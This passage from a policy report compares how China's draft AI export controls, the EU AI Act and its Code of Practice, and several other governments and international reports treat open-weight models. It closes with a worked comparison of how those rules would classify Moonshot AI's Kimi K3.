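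ChinaTalk links the new registration requirement to Manus, a start-up that developed AI agents in China before moving to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, officials could require a licence for a similar sale. ChinaTalk says the controls on large models, chips and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on sensitive data and hacking mainly protect state security. It adds that Xi links the two aims, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

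Other commentators see a source of leverage. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary from Hong Kong, argues that China is now building a bargaining position in technologies where it leads, equivalent to the United States' control of chips. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Beijing increasingly regards its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. The ministry denies targeting any country.

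Published weights would give China less leverage than its exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, because a magnet maker needs new supplies, while a company can keep using a model it has downloaded. China's leverage would come from withholding future versions. Shivam (2026) says in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen could face uncertainty about new releases and commercial terms.

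Access could also depend on diplomacy. The ministry promises easier exports between members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. China proposed this intergovernmental body in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Membership could help a poorer country get advanced models and support in using them. But a government that relied on these easier exports would have a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing.

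The United States had also restricted foreigners' access to AI. In June, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Both governments treated access to AI models as a national security matter, but they chose almost opposite targets. The American order cut foreigners off from an online service, while the Chinese ministries would leave online services alone and control transfers of the underlying technology.

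### Alibaba's flagship and other responses

ChinaTalk points out that the draft would not cover weights made public before the final rules take effect, so a company with a model above two trillion weights might publish it quickly to avoid them.

Alibaba, by contrast, offers its latest flagship Qwen model as a service but does not let customers download the full version. Ding and Anderson describe this decision and the reduced hacking abilities in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as part of a shift that followed the government's proposal.

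The timing does not show that the proposal caused Alibaba's decision. The company had kept an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft. It can charge for access to its best model while publishing others to attract developers. The ministry has said that it would approve open releases automatically, so the draft gave Alibaba no obvious need to withhold the weights. The draft may have given it a small incentive to do so, because selling access online requires no export licence. Concern about misuse is another possible reason. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at its competitor Tencent, said in November that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

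In early November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said that China was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines and wanted developers to build security into their models during development. Standards for that stage suit open-weight models, which depend on built-in safeguards, but officials would learn much more from a standard that made developers test a model after hostile fine-tuning than from one that only checked whether the original refused harmful requests.

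### Who gains oversight

A licence lets the government stop a release before anyone has downloaded the weights. The American testing framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, so China could have a stronger legal power over them than the United States. But China has promised open releases what Global Times calls "immediate approval upon filing", so officials would know a release was coming without having time to check whether the model was dangerous.

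The information companies must register is about trade. The main items in the announcement do not include safety test results, details of built-in safeguards or a plan for dealing with flaws found later. The ministries could turn the licence into a safety check by requiring such evidence for models with strong hacking or biological abilities and delaying approval until someone had reviewed it, though that would slow the open releases they say they want to encourage.

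The announcement gives the public almost no new means of inspecting a model. It does not require the ministry to publish the register or explain its decisions. If officials refused to license a model, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was that it was too good at hacking or that officials wanted to keep a commercial advantage. If the reason was hacking, people using an earlier version might never hear about the danger. A hospital in Kenya that runs a Chinese model would have no right to see the developer's tests or to complain to the ministry about a fault.

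Foreign inspectors could lose some of the access they have now. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on its own servers, but if Chinese developers respond to the controls by keeping their best models closed, it would have to test those models through the companies' online services. It would need the developer's consent to examine the weights, and possibly an export licence from the Chinese government.

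## The European Union, other governments and international bodies

While China's proposed licences would apply to models leaving the country, the European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, even if the developer is based in China or offers the model for free. Most other governments have no comparable law and depend largely on models built by American and Chinese companies. When a model's weights are open, these governments can examine and adapt it without asking the developer.

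### The EU's exemption for open-source models

A developer that uploads weights to a public platform is placing the model on the EU market, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). The legal duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider, and not on the platform. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU in its terms, as Tencent did in the licences for some of its Hunyuan models. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, although it may know little about how the model was made.

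The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the main duties and the exemption as they stood after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The exemption covers models with a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use.

| Duty | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
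|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft | No | No | Yes |

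The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing the weights already makes a model transparent. The second reason is only partly convincing, because the technical documentation has to describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and nobody can work that out from the weights. Officials can download an exempt model and test it, but the developer has no duty to keep a record of its own tests ready for them. The developer must still cooperate when the authorities ask for help.

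The two remaining duties concern the training data. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright. In the Commission's template for the public summary, developers list the main datasets, and larger developers also list the top tenth of the web domains they collected text from. A newspaper could learn from the summary that its website was a major source, but not whether a particular article was in the data.

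### Which licences qualify

To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution, require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, or restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, would qualify.

Kimi K3's licence would not qualify under the EU guidelines, because it requires larger cloud companies to sign a separate agreement before reselling access, and the guidelines list requirements of this kind as disqualifying. The revenue threshold is $20 million a year, which Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* notes is low enough to cover almost every company that resells access. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, calls K3's licence a modified MIT licence, but it is more restrictive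 than the modified MIT licence Moonshot used for Kimi K2. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, K2's licence added only a requirement that very large companies display the model's name. The EU guidelines allow a licence to require credit, so K2's terms might qualify.

Moonshot therefore owes the EU full documentation for K3 even if the model poses no systemic risk. This obligation depends on a commercial clause unrelated to safety, since the clause doesn't make K3 harder to inspect or easier to misuse. Charging for a model is also unrelated to safety, but a developer can lose the exemption by doing so, for example with a licence that is free for universities and paid for businesses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

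The guidelines do allow some safety measures. A developer can verify users before they download a model, as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate. The EU's standard is looser in this respect than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which allows no restrictions on use. BLOOM might qualify in the EU, although White and colleagues do not count it as open because of its restrictions on use.

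The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and do not bind the courts. A developer that lost its exemption over a licence clause could ask the EU's Court of Justice to read the Act differently.

### Why systemic risk ends the exemption

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and must be able to affect the EU market significantly and spread widely. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of weights and the size or quality of the training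 data.

The EU excuses developers of open models from transparency duties because open release itself provides some transparency. Lawmakers did not extend this exemption to the most capable models, because open release does not make a dangerous model less dangerous. Developers of those models, whether open or closed, must also test them with people who try to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

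Training DeepSeek V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a third of the number that triggers the presumption. A model of the same design would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as V3.

A developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue at the same time that the model should be left out of the category because it does not match the most advanced models. Developers of open-weight models can often make this argument, since their models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. But if the Commission routinely accepted it, open-weight models could become steadily more dangerous without ever entering the category. The law requires the Commission to adjust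 the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and after the July 2026 amendments the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

Someone who removes a covered model's safeguards using little compute would normally stay far below the Commission's threshold for modifiers, so the original developer's assessment may be the only one.

### The Code of Practice when a developer cannot see use

Developers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI and Mistral, which publish open-weight models, signed the whole Code, while Meta refused. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

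Several measures in the Code's safety and security chapter depend on how a developer releases a model, though the chapter has no separate track for open weights. Developers must make their safeguards strong enough for the chosen form of release, including against hostile fine-tuning. When testing for dangerous abilities, they must try about as hard to bring them out as a realistic attacker would. Such an attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so testing it only with prompts would not be enough. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is close to what the Code requires.

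After release, developers have to keep gathering information about risks. A closed developer can use its logs. The Code also lists methods that work without them:

- reading public forums, social media and software repositories for signs of how people use the model;
- checking whether known malware uses it;
- setting up forms for reporting incidents and paying people who find flaws;
- supporting outside researchers who study the model.

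These methods can find misuse that somebody has already noticed, but not a fraud ring that keeps its modified copy private.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are limited in the same way. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. If the incident involved a private copy, the developer may not learn this for months, if at all.

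The Code requires developers to protect a covered model's weights against theft until they publish or delete them. It exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that every stronger open release can lower the security that the Code requires for closed models. The Code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their models. Open-weight developers can meet this requirement more easily than closed ones, because publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access.

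### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission's AI Office mainly offered to help companies comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

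Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025, and Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had no grace period and had to comply from the start.

By December the enforcement powers were four months old, so the law's text is still a better guide to how the EU treats open weights than the record of its use. Recall is the power least suited to open weights, since it could reach the official download page and perhaps European hosting companies, but not private copies. The Act also does not require developers to get approval before publishing. Regulators can fine a developer after a careless release, which may deter the next one, but developers with no European office or revenue have less to lose.

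### Countries that rely on other people's models

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its 2023 white paper on AI regulation left oversight to existing regulators, who apply five general principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own sectors. The UK's main contribution on open weights has been technical. UK AISI staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, and tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released. The institute can't compel anyone to cooperate, and the strongest models come from abroad, so it needs the developer's voluntary cooperation to test a model before release.

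France is unusual in having a leading open-weight developer, Mistral. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposing codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules, and the French government saw the company as a way to depend less on American technology. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France and dozens of other countries signed a statement that called for AI to be "open" as well as safe and trustworthy, though this wording does not commit anyone to publishing weights. That year France also set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which brings together existing public laboratories and the national cybersecurity agency. As an EU member, France has to apply the AI Act to Mistral as it would to any other developer.

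Switzerland chose to pay for a fully open model. Apertus, which came out in September 2025, includes the training code, data sources and intermediate versions as well as the weights. Its developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their content. Outsiders can therefore study how the data shaped its answers. The larger version has 70 billion weights, all used for every token, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

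6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations.

That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so Apertus can keep the open-source exemption. It is also much weaker than the leading Chinese models, so a company that needs a strong programming agent would probably still choose one of those. In February 2025, the Swiss government decided against a general AI law. It plans to amend laws sector by sector and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that has no specific rules on open weights.

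Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Officials presented it as a response to the country's slow development and adoption of AI. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can advise the companies involved, but the law sets no fines for developers. Japan also subsidises computing power for domestic models through GENIAC, a programme which supported Rakuten AI 3.0. That model is derived from DeepSeek's work, which shows a limit of the policy. Public money can produce a Japanese-branded model with improved Japanese, but the country still depends on a foreign developer for the original training.

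Singapore has been more open about building on foreign weights. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts models to South-East Asian languages under the name SEA-LION, and has used base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Few commercial developers would put much work into Khmer or Lao. Singapore's voluntary 2024 governance framework for generative AI suggests dividing responsibility by how much control each party has, as cloud computing companies and their customers do. Under that approach, AI Singapore would be responsible for its own fine-tuning, and Alibaba for flaws in its base model. A small country would find it hard to hold Alibaba to its share, which helps explain why Singapore works so hard for international agreement on research.

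India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend using existing laws for now. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, calls "responsible openness" of models essential, along with fair access to computing power and data. When DeepSeek's R1 became popular in early 2025, he said India could deal with the privacy concerns by hosting the model on Indian servers. That would keep users' questions inside the country but leave the model unchanged. India also funds domestic models and cheap access to chips, partly because downloading a foreign model gives it no right to the next one.

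These governments gain more from open weights than the United States does, because they have fewer frontier developers of their own to inspect or regulate. They also have less influence over the risks. When a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco publishes a model, people in Tokyo and Delhi can download it immediately, and none of these governments can delay the release alone.

### What international reports agree on

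International scientific reports are the easiest source of advice for a government without a large testing institute. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. The report lists China, India and the EU among them, but not the United States. The Singapore Consensus, also by Bengio and colleagues, is narrower and sets priorities for technical research. Its contributors included staff from the EU's AI Office, the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and companies such as Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic.

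These two reports and the OECD's commentary on open weights largely agree on the facts. Open weights make research and local adaptation easier, nobody can reliably take them back, and people can remove their safeguards. The International AI Safety Report and the OECD both recommend assessing how much risk a release adds, and both warn that small additions can build up. The OECD adds that this added risk may differ between countries. The same published files might add little risk in a country with strong cyber defences and much more in one without them.

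The OECD also describes a risk to people who never use AI. A model can memorise private or copyrighted text from its training data, and publishing the weights lets anyone make unlimited attempts to extract it. On a closed service, the operator can at least filter the output and block someone who keeps trying.

The reports differ in how seriously they take biological misuse. The OECD, writing after OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, called it possible but uncertain because the evidence was limited. By July 2026 the Singapore Consensus expressed more concern, noting that models had outperformed experts with PhDs on some relevant tests and that people could consistently get around the safeguards. The newer assessment takes account of stronger models, though both assessments are compatible with the laboratory trial of novices.

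The International AI Safety Report says it makes no specific policy recommendations, yet its chapter on open weights says that developers should not release models without evaluating the risks, and that they need extra tests because others can fine-tune the weights. The Singapore Consensus likewise includes hostile fine-tuning of models before release among its research priorities, along with better data filtering, lasting removal of dangerous knowledge, and ways to trace harmful models. It also calls for preparing society for misuse, since prevention can't be relied on once weights are public. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On that view, more research will not help much unless governments or customers make developers apply it.

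Bengio and colleagues also consider the theft of a closed model's weights, though they knew of no confirmed public case by December 2025. Such a theft would resemble an open release, except that the developer would not have planned staged access and might have relied on filters that the thief would not have. The possibility of theft weakens the argument that keeping a model closed keeps it out of the wrong hands, especially if a hostile state wants it.

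The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its remit extends beyond the emerging risks of frontier AI, and the Assembly asked it for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. Governments discuss the panel's work at a UN dialogue on AI governance.

None of these reports is binding. The Singapore Consensus says it is not a policy document, and the OECD's commentary does not claim to represent the organisation's official views. Their influence depends on governments turning the shared findings into rules. For instance, a country without its own experts could copy the advice on hostile fine-tuning into its purchasing rules and refuse to buy a model whose developer had not followed it.

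### How four sets of rules would treat Kimi K3

Governments that agree on the facts can still classify the same model differently. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. By the usual estimate, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations if Moonshot trained it on more than

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 104 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

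K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold used in California and in China's draft, ten times as many as it would need to reach the EU's. If Moonshot used only the 15.5 trillion tokens it reported for Kimi K2, K3's main training took about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, just under the EU's threshold, though later training also counts towards the total. In October, ChinaTalk estimated that the largest released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. K3 is therefore probably above the EU's threshold and almost certainly below California's.

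| Rules | Test | How they would classify a model like K3 | Could the authority stop the weights coming out? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or designation | Probably a model with systemic risk. Its licence would fail the open-source test anyway | It does not approve releases in advance, but can order measures and fine the developer | In force |
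| China's export catalogue | Two trillion weights, 10<sup>26</sup> calculations or world-leading capability | Licence needed because of its size, though K3's own weights are already public | Yes, by refusing a licence, but it promises open releases automatic approval | Draft, with temporary registration in force |
| US federal testing framework | Reportedly excludes open-weight models | Outside the framework | No, the framework is voluntary | Exclusion reported by unnamed sources only |
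| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | Almost certainly not a frontier model | No, it requires reports and not approval | In force |

China's draft would cover K3's successor because of its size, while the EU probably covers K3 because of the amount of computation used to train it. A slightly smaller model, or one with a shorter training run, could fall below these thresholds without being any safer. The Commission could still designate such a model, and the Chinese ministries could still count it as world-leading, but both would have to judge what the model can do. UK AISI and CAISI had started to measure K3's capabilities before its weights were public.
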